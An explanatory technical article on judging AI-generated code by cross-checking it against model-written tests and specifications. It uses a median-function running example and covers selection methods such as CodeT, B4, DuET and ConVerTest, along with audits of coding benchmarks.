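# Cross-checking AI-generated code against independently generated tests and specifications

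## What programs, tests and specifications can show about one another

Cross-checking is a way to judge AI-generated code when there is no trusted answer to compare it with. A language model writes a program for some task. The same model, or another one, also writes tests, further programs, or a specification of what the program must do, and a computer then compares them all with one another. Any of them may be wrong. This difficulty is old in software engineering, but Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that language models make it worse because they produce code faster than people can review it, and the code tends to look right and pass a few tests even where it departs from what the user meant.

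### Programs, tests, oracles and specifications

In most of what follows, a program is a function that takes an input and returns an output. A test is an input paired with an expected output. A program passes the test if, given that input, it finishes without an error and returns the expected output. In a generated test, a model writes both the input and the expected output, so the expected output can be wrong, just as the code can.

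In software testing, an oracle is anything that determines whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 work. Howden used the term broadly. A 1981 passage of his, which the testing blog DevelopSense reproduces, lists tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal design descriptions. The expected output in a test is an oracle for a single input. A trusted reference program is an oracle for many inputs, and so is a property that every correct output has. A person who looks at the output and knows what it should be is also an oracle.

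A specification states what a program must do. It can be written in prose, as a condition that a computer can evaluate, or in a formal language. The most useful part for checking is usually the postcondition, which the output must satisfy for every permitted input. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for checking code against formal annotations, uses the example of a function that finds the largest element of an array. The precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, is that the array is not empty. The postconditions are that the result is at least as large as every element and that it is itself an element. Without the second postcondition, a function that returned the maximum plus one would satisfy the specification.

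Programs, tests and specifications are all meant to reflect what the user wants. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, reserve the word "specification" for that ideal of correctness and warn that the written requirements may well differ from it. Lahiri uses the word for the written artefact and calls the ideal the user's intent. Lahiri's usage is more convenient when models write specifications, because it allows a specification to be wrong.

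A language model draws its text at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a different program on each draw. One of these candidate programs may be correct even if the first is wrong. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that one version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, had a success rate of 33.5% for a single sample on a benchmark of Python problems, and 77.4% for at least one success in a hundred samples. So a correct program is often among the samples, but it still has to be identified.

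The running example is a small task, returning the median of a list of numbers. For a list of odd length, the median is the middle value in sorted order. A list of even length has two middle values, and the user wants their average. Suppose a model writes three candidate programs. The first is correct. The second skips the sorting step and uses the middle of the list as given. The third sorts correctly but returns the lower of the two middle values for lists of even length.

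| Candidate | Output on [1,2,3] | Output on [3,1,2] | Output on [1,2,3,4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Does not sort | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Takes the lower middle value | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On [1,2,3] the three are indistinguishable, and a test with that input would pass them all.

### Three comparisons

When a program fails a test, at least one of the two is wrong, provided the user's intent allows only one answer for that input. The failure doesn't show which. Suppose the user wants the median of a list, and a test pairs the input [3,1,2] with the expected output 2. The candidate that does not sort returns 1 and fails, and here the program is wrong. Another test pairs [1,2,3,4] with 2. The correct candidate returns 2.5 and fails because the test is wrong, so discarding the program would be a false rejection. The same test can also lead to a false acceptance, because the candidate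 that takes the lower middle value passes it and may be kept.

When a program's output matches a test's expected output, either both are right or both are wrong in the same way, and the run can't show which. A pass shows only that the program and test agree on that input. It doesn't show whether they agree on other inputs, as the column for [1,2,3] illustrates.

When a task allows more than one acceptable output, a program can fail a test even though its output is acceptable. Staats and colleagues describe an oracle that requires exactly 1⅓ and so fails a program that returns 1.3334, which is accurate enough for its purpose. The rule that either the program or the test must be wrong when they disagree holds here only if the test counts as a claim that no other output is acceptable. In that case the test is wrong because it is too strict.

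**Program with specification.** A computer runs the program and evaluates the postcondition on its output. Nobody has to work out the expected outputs, so the computer can check thousands of inputs. A plausible postcondition for the median is that at least half of the elements are no greater than the result and at least half are no smaller. On [3,1,2], the candidate that does not sort returns 1. Only one of the three elements is no greater than 1, so the postcondition fails and exposes the bug.

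The candidate that takes the lower middle value satisfies the postcondition. On [1,2,3,4] it returns 2, where two elements are no greater than 2 and three are no smaller. Any number from 2 to 3 would also satisfy the postcondition. The postcondition holds for every correct output, so it never causes a false rejection, but it is too weak to single out the output the user wants.

A specification also allows a stronger check than running the program. A program verifier, such as the one that comes with the programming language Dafny, tries to prove mathematically that the code satisfies its specification. As Lahiri points out, a proof covers every input, while tests cover only finitely many. But a proof still only compares the code with the specification. A verifier could correctly prove that the lower-middle candidate satisfies the postcondition above for every non-empty list, and the user would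 still get 2 instead of 2.5.

When a run violates a postcondition, something is wrong with the program or the postcondition, and anybody can inspect the input that caused the violation. A failed proof does not show that either is wrong, because the tool may not have been strong enough to find the proof. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this about one of their own checks, in which Dafny may fail to prove that two sets of annotations are equivalent even when they are.

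**Test with specification.** This comparison needs no program, because a computer can evaluate the postcondition on the test's input and expected output. Lahiri describes two measures built on this idea. A specification is sound with respect to a set of tests if every test satisfies it. Its completeness is the share of altered expected outputs that it rejects. For the median, the pair of [1,2,3,4] and 2.5 satisfies the half-and-half postcondition. If 2.5 is changed to 7, the postcondition fails, as it should. If it is changed to 2, the postcondition still holds, so the specification accepts two tests that contradict each other. This check reveals the weakness before anyone has written the program.

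The measures depend on the quality of the tests and alterations. A handful of tests may miss valid behaviour that the specification would reject, and Lahiri adds that the alterations should resemble the errors that people and models make. An alteration to 7 is easy to catch and not very informative.

The literature uses "sound" and "complete" inconsistently. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour. Both Staats et al. and Barr et al. call an oracle with that property complete, and call an oracle sound if whatever passes it is correct. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" describe the two failures without this ambiguity.

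None of the three comparisons involves the user's intent directly. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Adding a specification does not solve this problem. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) observes that a generated specification "only relocates the trust problem", since the translation from the user's words into logic can also go wrong. Lahiri holds that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification.

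### Slips and misreadings

The two faulty candidates contain different kinds of error, and how much cross-checking can help depends on the kind. Omitting the sort is a slip, where the author understood the requirement but made a mistake in carrying it out. Taking the lower middle value is a misreading, because the code does what its author intended but the author misunderstood the task.

A slip in the program usually has no counterpart in the test. Someone writing a test for [3,1,2] works out the median of three numbers and has no line of code to forget. They may make a different slip, but the program and test will agree only if both errors produce the same wrong value on the same input. That can happen, for example if the test writer picks the middle element of the unsorted list by eye and writes 1, but it requires a coincidence or a mistake that comes naturally to both.

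A misreading can produce the same error in a program, test and specification without any coincidence. If whoever writes the test also takes "median" to mean the lower middle value, the test pairs [1,2,3,4] with 2, and the faulty program passes. A postcondition from the same source might require the result to be an element of the list, which allows 2 but rules out the correct answer, 2.5. The program, test and specification then agree in all three comparisons, so a majority vote would select the wrong behaviour, and a correct program would fail both the test and the postcondition. This is a shared error: the same wrong behaviour in two or more artefacts, which therefore agree with one another.

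It is also a reasonable misreading. The Python documentation's *statistics* page describes both `median`, which averages the two middle values, and `median_low`, which returns the smaller of them. It recommends `median_low` or `median_high` for data that can be ordered but not added. The third candidate would therefore be correct for another user. Lahiri's own example has the same kind of ambiguity, which careful coding cannot resolve. "Remove duplicates" from [1,2,3,2,4] can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4].

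*Are They All Good?* (2025), a study of the reasoning that models write before their code, distinguishes misunderstood explicit requirements from implicit requirements that the model fails to recognise. In an example of the first kind, from a task on file paths and wildcard patterns, the model's reasoning overlooked a stated requirement to leave existing patterns unchanged. The second kind includes boundary values and missing exception handling. Tests can repeat these omissions, just as they can repeat wrong definitions. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes a case in which a developer and a model both miss an edge case such as an empty slice, so the unit test passes and the production code stays broken. Similarly, all three median candidates might crash on an empty list without any test to reveal it.

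### Two meanings of "independent"

The obvious remedy is to have someone else write the tests. People call such tests independent, but the word has two senses, and the argument for cross-checking depends on the one that is harder to achieve.

In the first, procedural sense, the author of one artefact has not seen the other. An engineer can arrange this by giving the test-writing model the task description but not the program. This is worth doing because a model that sees the lower-middle candidate may copy its output, 2, as the expected value. According to Sion and April (2026) in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a separate testing agent reduces the correlation between errors only if it does not inherit the first agent's interpretation of the task. It can inherit that interpretation from the code, the tests or the first agent's explanations.

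In the second, statistical sense, two errors are independent if the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities. Separate authorship does not guarantee this. Suppose a model faces ten tasks. Nine have clear descriptions, which it never misreads, but the tenth is ambiguous, and the model misreads it with probability 0.9 on each draw. For a task picked at random, the program reflects a misreading with probability 0.09, and so does a test from a separate draw. If these errors were independent across tasks, both would occur with probability 0.0081. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081, ten times as high.

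In this example, neither author cheated, and the test's author never saw the program. Their errors still cluster because both faced the same hard task. On that tenth task, the program and the test both take the wrong reading with probability 0.81 and both take the right one with probability 0.01, so when they agree, they are wrong in 81 cases out of 82.

Chen and colleagues' selection method explicitly assumes that programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, given the problem. Separate draws satisfy that assumption even in the example above, but they do not guarantee that the model's usual interpretation of the problem is correct.

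Using a different model for the tests removes some of the common causes of correlated errors. Sion and April distinguish independence of context from independence of model because two agents with the same underlying model share training data and inductive biases, so part of the correlation may persist even when neither sees the other's work. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, long before language models, in which independently developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. Even unrelated authors work from the same task description, and if it asks only for "the median", both have to guess what the user wants for a list of even length.

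## Generating tests and removing wrong ones

A language model can write tests for a function before any code for it exists. In the procedure of Chen and colleagues, the model receives the task description and the first line of the function, with an empty body, and continues from the word `assert`. For the median, the prompt would look like this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
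    pass

# check the correctness of median
assert
```

In Python, `pass` does nothing. Here it fills in for the function body, so the model is unlikely to write one, and the comment indicates that tests should follow. A likely continuation is `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`, which contains an input and its expected output. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 continuations per task and kept up to five well-formed assertions from each, so a task could have as many as 500 tests. They first deleted any worked examples from the description, because those would have given the model real tests.

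The researchers checked the tests by running them against the benchmark's own reference solution. They call a test "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but at least one generated program passes it. The distinction matters when tests are used to rank programs. A test that expects 7 as the median of [1,2,3,4] is wrong, but all three median candidates fail it, so it favours none of them. A test that expects 2 for the same list is toxic, because it gives a point to the candidate that returns the lower middle value.

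### Inputs and expected outputs

A test's input is easier to write than its expected output. The input only has to be valid for the task, so any non-empty list of numbers will do for a function that finds the median. A good set of inputs also needs variety, such as lists of odd and even length, repeated values and a single element, but a model can list these cases without solving the task for any of them. It can also write a short program that produces thousands of random lists. The expected output usually has only one right value, and finding it means solving the task for that input. This is easy for [1,2,3,4], but a model that writes down the median of 500 random numbers without working it out step by step will probably get it wrong.

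Property-based tests are one way to avoid the problem because, unlike the example tests described so far, they don't need expected outputs. A property-based test states a condition that should hold for every permitted input, and a tool generates random inputs to look for one that breaks it. The condition can be a postcondition, or it can relate the outputs of several runs. For instance, shuffling a list should leave its median unchanged, and negating every number should negate the median.

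These two properties catch both faulty candidates. The candidate that does not sort returns 2 on [1,2,3] and 1 on [3,1,2], which breaks the shuffling property. The one that takes the lower middle value returns 2 on [1,2,3,4] but −3 on [−1,−2,−3,−4], which breaks the negation property.

Properties can be too loose. A function that returns the mean, or one that always returns 0, would satisfy both of these properties. A single example test, [1,2,6] with the expected output 2, rejects both functions. A model can also get a property wrong. If the user wants the lower middle value, the negation property rejects every correct program. Writing properties avoids the arithmetic of working out expected outputs, but it still requires understanding the task.

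### How often generated tests are wrong

In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Amazon Q Developer and Llama 3.3 70B write test suites for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. One prompt gave the model the task description and the other gave it the reference code. The researchers ran the suites against the reference code and counted 151 errors.

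Of these, 98 (64.9%) were assertion errors, where the code's behaviour did not match what the test expected. Llama produced 42 of them, Amazon Q 37 and GPT-4o 19, and they were somewhat more common with the code in the prompt (57) than without it (41). The next largest group was 17 indentation errors, all from Amazon Q, which often left test functions unfinished. The rest were mostly syntax errors, missing names and wrong types. Running a test exposes errors of this sort immediately, but a wrong expected value is harder to detect without the reference code.

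The study's percentages are shares of the total errors. GPT-4o accounted for about 17% of them, but the share of its own assertions that were wrong may be different, because the researchers did not divide the error counts by the number of assertions.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often model-written tests are valid, meaning that they run without error against the benchmark's reference program. It evaluated GPT-5-Mini, Qwen3-Coder and Gemma 3.3 on BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks call many software libraries, and LBPP, a set of 161 hand-written Python problems. When a model wrote each test in a single step from the description, between 35% and 70% of the tests were valid, depending on the model and the benchmark. Each figure is based on at least 1,500 tests. None of the three is a current frontier model, and newer models probably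 do better, but these error rates are high for tests meant to judge code.

Two graduate students also sorted 100 of the invalid tests by cause. They agreed on 79% of them, and a third student settled the rest.

| Cause | Share of 100 invalid tests |
|---|---|
| Expects behaviour that the description does not ask for | 28 |
| Calls a library function wrongly | 19 |
| Misunderstands the function's logic | 15 |
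| Misreads an edge case | 12 |
| Description is ambiguous or incomplete | 12 |
| Uses an input that the task forbids | 7 |
| Expects the wrong output format | 7 |

An example of the most common cause would be a test that requires the function to reorder the original list when the description asks only for a sorted list as the result. In total, 67 wrong tests were attributed to confusion over what the function should do, counting this cause along with misunderstood logic, misread edge cases and ambiguous descriptions. Some of these may be simple miscalculations, since the classification has no category for those. But if most are misreadings, a program from the same model could easily contain the same mistakes.

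### DuET: predicting the output in two ways

*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes the test's input as given and tries to improve the expected output. An earlier method, TestChain, has a model write a program for the task, runs it on the test's input, and uses the result as the expected output. The model doesn't have to work out the output itself, but any bug in the program carries over into the test. If the program doesn't sort the list, the test will pair [3,1,2] with an expected output of 1.

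DuET adds a second route, in which the model writes pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in semi-formal language, and then works through it step by step for the given input. Pseudocode for the median might read "sort the list, then take the middle value, or the average of the two middle values". This outline has no indices or syntax to get wrong, but the model has to carry out the steps itself and can lose track in a long loop. Running real code avoids that problem, but the computer also executes any bugs in the code.

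The system collects ten outputs from each route and holds a vote. The score of a possible output *o* is

score(*o*) = *w*₁ × (code runs that gave *o*) + *w*₂ × (pseudocode runs that gave *o*).

Both weights normally have the same base value. If all the valid outputs on one route agree, that route's weight rises to a fixed higher value, and the output with the highest score becomes the expected output.

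As a short example, suppose each route has five runs. On the code route, three programs fail to sort [3,1,2] and return 1, while the other two return 2, so this route alone would choose 1. On the pseudocode route, four runs give 2 and one makes a tracking error and gives 3. With equal weights, 2 gets six votes, 1 gets three and 3 gets one, so the test is correct. The vote works here because the two routes produce different errors. The same misreading could affect both routes, and the extra weight for unanimity would then reinforce the error.

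Han and colleagues tested DuET on the output-prediction task of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. On 442 problems, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo predicted the right output 65.8% of the time without help and 74.2% with a majority vote. TestChain with a vote reached 75.5%, and DuET reached 81.1%. The 13.6-point improvement reported in the paper's abstract compares DuET with a published score of 67.5% for the plain model. The gain over TestChain with a vote is 5.6 points, and some of it may come from the larger vote, since DuET had twenty outputs to choose from and the baselines had ten.

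A comparison of four models used a smaller set of 76 recent problems, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. All the methods used voting.

| Model | Direct prediction | Running code (TestChain) | Pseudocode only | DuET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.4% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 46.3% | 34.4% | 53.3% |
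| Mistral Large | 59.2% | 55.7% | 46.3% | 67.1% |

Pseudocode alone did worse than running code for every model, but combining the two always did better than running code alone. This would be expected if the two methods tend to fail on different problems. The sample is small, though, and for GPT-4 Turbo, DuET and TestChain differ by five or six problems.

Han and colleagues also split the problems by whether GPT-4 Turbo's generated code was correct. When the code was correct, running it gave the right output every time, while pseudocode did so 86.7% of the time and DuET 97.3%. So in DuET, wrong outputs from pseudocode sometimes outvote right outputs from the code. When the code was wrong on at least one test input, running it gave the right output only 39.4% of the time, so a second method can help much more in those cases.

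Better expected outputs should also help in choosing among candidate programs, but the benefit depended heavily on the source of the outputs. With Llama 3.1 8B on 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems, a program picked without any filter was correct 33.9% of the time. Filtering with tests whose outputs the model predicted directly, as Chen and colleagues did, raised this to 54.2%. Filtering with TestChain's tests gave 48.6%, and DuET's gave 57.4%. Han and colleagues suspect that when the programs being judged also supply the expected outputs, the tests mostly repeat the majority's behaviour. Such tests add little when most programs are right and mislead when most are wrong, which is when a filter would be useful.

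### ConVerTest: discarding tests that the code contradicts

Taherkhani and colleagues built ConVerTest, a system that tries to improve tests as the model writes them and then throws out the ones that still look wrong. The system never uses the reference program; the researchers use it only to measure the results.

The model first writes test stubs, each with a scenario and an input but no expected output. Taherkhani and colleagues leave the outputs for a second step because a model that has to write inputs and outputs together may stick to simple inputs whose outputs it can safely work out. The model then completes each stub several times, and the system keeps the most common completion, a majority vote known as self-consistency. The system compares the completions by their parsed structure, so that a different variable name does not count as a different answer.

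The model also writes candidate programs. For these, the system uses chain-of-verification rather than a vote over their text, because two correct programs can look completely different. The model drafts a program, writes questions about it (does it handle an empty list?), answers them by reasoning about the code, and revises the program if an answer reveals a fault. It repeats this until it finds no more faults. The system runs the whole process several times to get several candidates.

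Finally, a consensus filter runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and ranks groups higher if they pass more tests and contain more programs. The system then uses one program from the top group as the reference and discards every test that program fails.

The table gives the share of valid tests at each stage. The first three columns are the baselines: writing the whole test in one step, writing a stub and completing it once, and writing a stub and voting over several completions.

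| Benchmark and model | One step | Stub, one completion | Stub, vote | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5-Mini | 61% | 68% | 72% | 86% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 70% | 76% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma 3.3 | 35% | 45% | 51% | 90% |
| LBPP, GPT-5-Mini | 70% | 74% | 77% | 84% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 54% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| LBPP, Gemma 3.3 | 38% | 45% | 53% | 84% |

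Splitting the task and voting added 7 to 19 points, and the filter added another 7 to 39. The filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests, and the suites' mutation scores fell by no more than two points. A mutation score measures how sensitive tests are to bugs. To compute it, a tool makes many small changes to a correct program and calculates the share of changed versions that at least one test catches.

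Taherkhani and colleagues removed parts of the system one by one to measure their effects. Removing chain-of-verification lowered the share of tests that were valid in only one of the six combinations, from 86% to 83%. However, the filter discarded more valid tests, because weaker programs failed them. For Qwen3-Coder on BigCodeBench-Hard, it kept 85% of the valid tests, down from 91%. The filter accounts for most of the gain in validity. For the same model and benchmark, 62% of tests were valid without a filter, 86% with the filter, one-step tests and unrevised programs, and 91% with the full system. The stubs matter more for how thorough the tests are. On LBPP, GPT-5-Mini's mutation score was 65% with the full system and 42% with the filter alone.

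Between 9% and 16% of the surviving tests were still invalid. The filter keeps a test only if the chosen program passes it, so in each of these cases the program and the test agree with each other but not with the benchmark's reference. Many of the remaining errors are probably shared by the program and the test, so rerunning the same programs on the same tests won't reveal them. In other cases, the description may allow two readings, with the model's output following one and the reference program following the other.

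### Human-written tests

A human-written reference can also be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI published two audits of benchmarks built from real software projects, where the tests come from the developers who made the original change.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report, changes the code, and succeeds if the project's tests pass. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set. In a later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct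 fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour outside the task. For one problem, the tests covered three bugs fixed by the original change, but the task description mentioned only one.

These faults cause false rejections. OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so the audit was bound to find tests that are too strict and was unlikely to find tests that are too lax. For the same reason, 59.4% does not estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500, a minimum because nobody re-examined the other 362.

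OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement, for tests that reject correct solutions and tests that accept incorrect ones. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five per task and working separately, judged 249 broken (34.1%). They found overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete solution could pass. They named this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

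False acceptance can be far more common with ordinary test suites. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on 212 small changes from the history of eight C projects, made up of 187 bug fixes and 25 new features. They gave each model the original file and a prompt based on the developers' description of the change, then ran the project's test suite on the result where they could. Two doctoral students then independently inspected all 212 changes from each model, tracing the code with inputs that should trigger the bug or use the new feature.

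GPT-4o's code passed the test suite in 124 of the 143 cases where a suite could run (87%), but the inspectors judged only 69 of its 212 changes correct (33%). The gap was widest for FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video, where all 56 test runs passed but only 10 of the 75 changes were correct. At least 46 wrong changes to FFmpeg therefore passed every test.

The models are old or small, but the result depends more on the tests than on the models. Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the existing suite checks only that everything else still works. For eight of the FFmpeg changes, GPT-4o returned the original code unchanged. If a suite passed before the fix and has no test for the bug, it will also pass the unchanged code.

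## Choosing a program by its agreement with generated tests

Once a model has written several programs and a set of tests for a task, a computer can run every program on every test and record the results in a pass matrix, with one row per program and one column per test. An entry is 1 if the program passes the test and 0 if it fails. A selection rule picks one program using only this matrix, so any clue about which tests are wrong has to come from the pattern of 1s and 0s.

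Suppose the model writes three tests for the median task. Two are right, but the third checks for the lower of the two middle values, when the user wants their average.

| Candidate | [1,2,3] → 2 | [3,1,2] → 2 | [1,2,3,4] → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not sort | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the lower middle value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An incorrect program passes every test, but the correct program fails the last one. A selection rule can choose the correct program only if there is some reason to discount that test.

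### MaxPass and CodeT

The simplest rule, MaxPass, returns the program that passes the most tests. In this example, it picks the program that takes the lower middle value. MaxPass counts every pass in a program's favour, so toxic tests like the last one can make it pick a wrong program.

CodeT, the method of Chen and colleagues, also takes into account how many programs behave alike. Like ConVerTest's filter, it groups the programs whose rows are identical. Each group, together with the tests that its members pass, forms a consensus set, and the set's score is

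number of programs × number of tests.

CodeT returns any program from the set with the highest score. In the median example, each set contains one program, so the scores are 2, 1 and 3, and CodeT returns the same wrong program as MaxPass. If the model had written the correct program twice, the set containing it would have scored 4, and CodeT would have returned a correct program.

The method relies on incorrect programs being diverse. There are many ways to get a task wrong, so two incorrect programs should rarely pass exactly the same tests by chance, whereas correct programs should always do so. Chen and colleagues assume this, and also that programs and tests are sampled independently. They adapted the method from RANSAC, a 1981 algorithm for fitting a model to data with many outliers. RANSAC repeatedly fits the model to a small random sample and counts how many other data points agree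 with it.

Because CodeT multiplies the two counts, a set with more programs can beat one that passes more tests. One HumanEval problem asks whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. Among the programs from an early Codex model, 61 were correct and passed 218 tests, while 30 got the boundary wrong and passed 226. MaxPass would select an incorrect program, but CodeT scores the sets 13,298 and 6,780 and selects a correct one.

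The multiplication can also favor incorrect programs. Another problem says to sort an array in an order that depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)", meaning the first value plus the last. Four programs added up the whole array and passed 138 tests. Three correctly added only the first and last values and passed 158. CodeT scored the incorrect group 552 (4 × 138) and the correct group 474 (3 × 158), so one extra program outweighed 20 extra tests.

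### B4: a score from four unknown probabilities

CodeT's product is a rule of thumb. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, start instead from a probability model and look for the combination of correct programs and correct tests that best explains the matrix. They make three assumptions, besides supposing that at least one program is correct:

- All correct programs pass exactly the same tests, and those are the correct tests.
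- Whether one program or test is correct is independent of whether any other is.
- Whether a program passes a test depends only on whether each of them is correct.

The model then has four unknown probabilities.

| Symbol | Probability that |
|---|---|
| *θ*ₚ | a program is correct |
| *θ*ₜ | a test is correct |
| *θ*₁ | an incorrect program passes a correct test |
| *θ*₀ | an incorrect program passes an incorrect test |

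Correct programs need no such probability, because they pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one.

In principle, any combination of the *N* programs and *M* tests could be the correct one, which gives 2 to the power *N* + *M* possibilities. The assumption about correct programs rules out most of these, since programs with different rows can't all be correct. B4 also treats programs with identical rows alike, which leaves one possibility per consensus set.

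To score a set, B4 supposes that its *n*ₚ programs and *n*ₜ tests are correct and that everything else is wrong. It then looks at the rows of the incorrect programs. In the columns of the correct tests, these rows contain *n*₁ passes and *f*₁ failures. Each pass has probability *θ*₁ and each failure 1 − *θ*₁, so together they have the probability

*θ*₁^*n*₁ × (1 − *θ*₁)^*f*₁.

The columns of the incorrect tests give the same expression with *θ*₀, *n*₀ and *f*₀. The probability of the supposition has two factors. The factor for the programs is *θ*ₚ^*n*ₚ × (1 − *θ*ₚ)^(*N* − *n*ₚ), and the factor for the tests is the same expression with *θ*ₜ, *n*ₜ and *M*. The score would be the product of all four expressions, but the four probabilities are unknown.

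Since nobody does, B4 averages each expression over all values of its *θ* from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the values that seem plausible beforehand. The weights follow a beta distribution, which is proportional to *θ*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *θ*)^(*b* − 1). Choosing *a* much larger than *b* puts most of the weight near 1, and choosing *b* much larger puts it near 0. For an expression with *n* passes and *f* failures, the average is then proportional to

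∫ *θ*^(*n* + *a* − 1) × (1 − *θ*)^(*f* + *b* − 1) d*θ* = B(*n* + *a*, *f* + *b*).

B is the Beta function. For whole numbers, B(*p*, *q*) = (*p* − 1)! (*q* − 1)! / (*p* + *q* − 1)!. Four unknown probabilities lead to four Beta functions, hence the name:

score = B(*n*₁ + 1, *f*₁ + 1) × B(*n*₀ + 1, *f*₀ + *β*₀) × B(*n*ₚ + *α*, *N* − *n*ₚ + 1) × B(*n*ₜ + *α*, *M* − *n*ₜ + 1).

The constants encode B4's assumptions before the matrix is taken into account. The two 1s in the first factor make every value of *θ*₁ equally plausible. A large *β*₀ reflects the assumption that *θ*₀ is close to zero, because an incorrect program passes an incorrect test only if their errors match. A large *α* favours sets with many programs and tests, as CodeT does. Chen, Hong and colleagues checked the first two choices against programs and tests that five models generated for HumanEval. The measured values of *θ*₀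 were mostly near zero, and those of *θ*₁ were spread roughly evenly.

### A worked example

Chen, Hong and colleagues illustrate the three rules with a function that should return the sum of two numbers. Programs A and B are correct, and tests 4 and 5 are wrong.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
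| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

MaxPass returns C, which is incorrect. CodeT and B4 both return A or B. The B4 scores use *β*₀ = *α* = 10.

| Consensus set | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, tests 1 to 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1.20 × 10⁻¹² |
| C, tests 2 to 5 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ |
| D, tests 3 and 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

For the set with A and B, the incorrect programs, C and D, together have three passes and three failures on tests 1 to 3, and three passes and one failure on tests 4 and 5. The score is therefore B(4, 4) × B(4, 11) × B(12, 3) × B(13, 3).

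Suppose the model writes C once more. The copy adds no new information about the task, but C's set now scores 2 × 4 = 8 in CodeT, against 6 for the correct set, so CodeT returns an incorrect program. B4 also fails, because with the same settings it gives C's set about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the correct set about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

B4's success on the original four programs also depends on its settings. In their experiments on real benchmarks, Chen, Hong and colleagues used much larger values, such as *β*₀ = 10,000 and *α* = 1,000. With these, the formula ranks C's set above the correct one by a factor of almost 60, even without the extra copy. Wrong programs passed wrong tests three times if A and B are correct, but only twice if C is correct. Under a large *β*₀, each such pass is assumed to be nearly impossible, so the one extra pass decides the ranking. These settings were meant for matrices with many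 more programs and tests than this tiny example, but it shows how strongly B4 can assume that wrong programs and wrong tests won't share errors.

### Adding more programs or more tests

Chen, Hong and colleagues also prove when MaxPass and CodeT can be expected to work. Numbers from their simulations, which are based on measurements of CodeGen, an older open model, make the theorems easier to follow. In these simulations, 20% of programs and 30% of tests are correct, and an incorrect program passes 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones.

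With 30 tests, nine are correct on average, and a correct program passes exactly those nine. An incorrect program passes 9 × 0.4 + 21 × 0.1 = 5.7 on average, but has about an 8.6% chance of passing nine or more. If eight of ten programs are incorrect, the chance that at least one of them passes as many tests as the correct programs, or more, is about one half. With 80 incorrect programs, it is over 99%. This illustrates the theorem that MaxPass's accuracy falls exponentially towards zero as the number of incorrect programs grows, because a single incorrect program that passes enough tests by chance can make it choose wrongly.

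A larger number of correct tests has the opposite effect. With 300 tests in the same proportions, a correct program passes 90 and an incorrect one averages 57, so an incorrect program rarely matches a correct one by luck.

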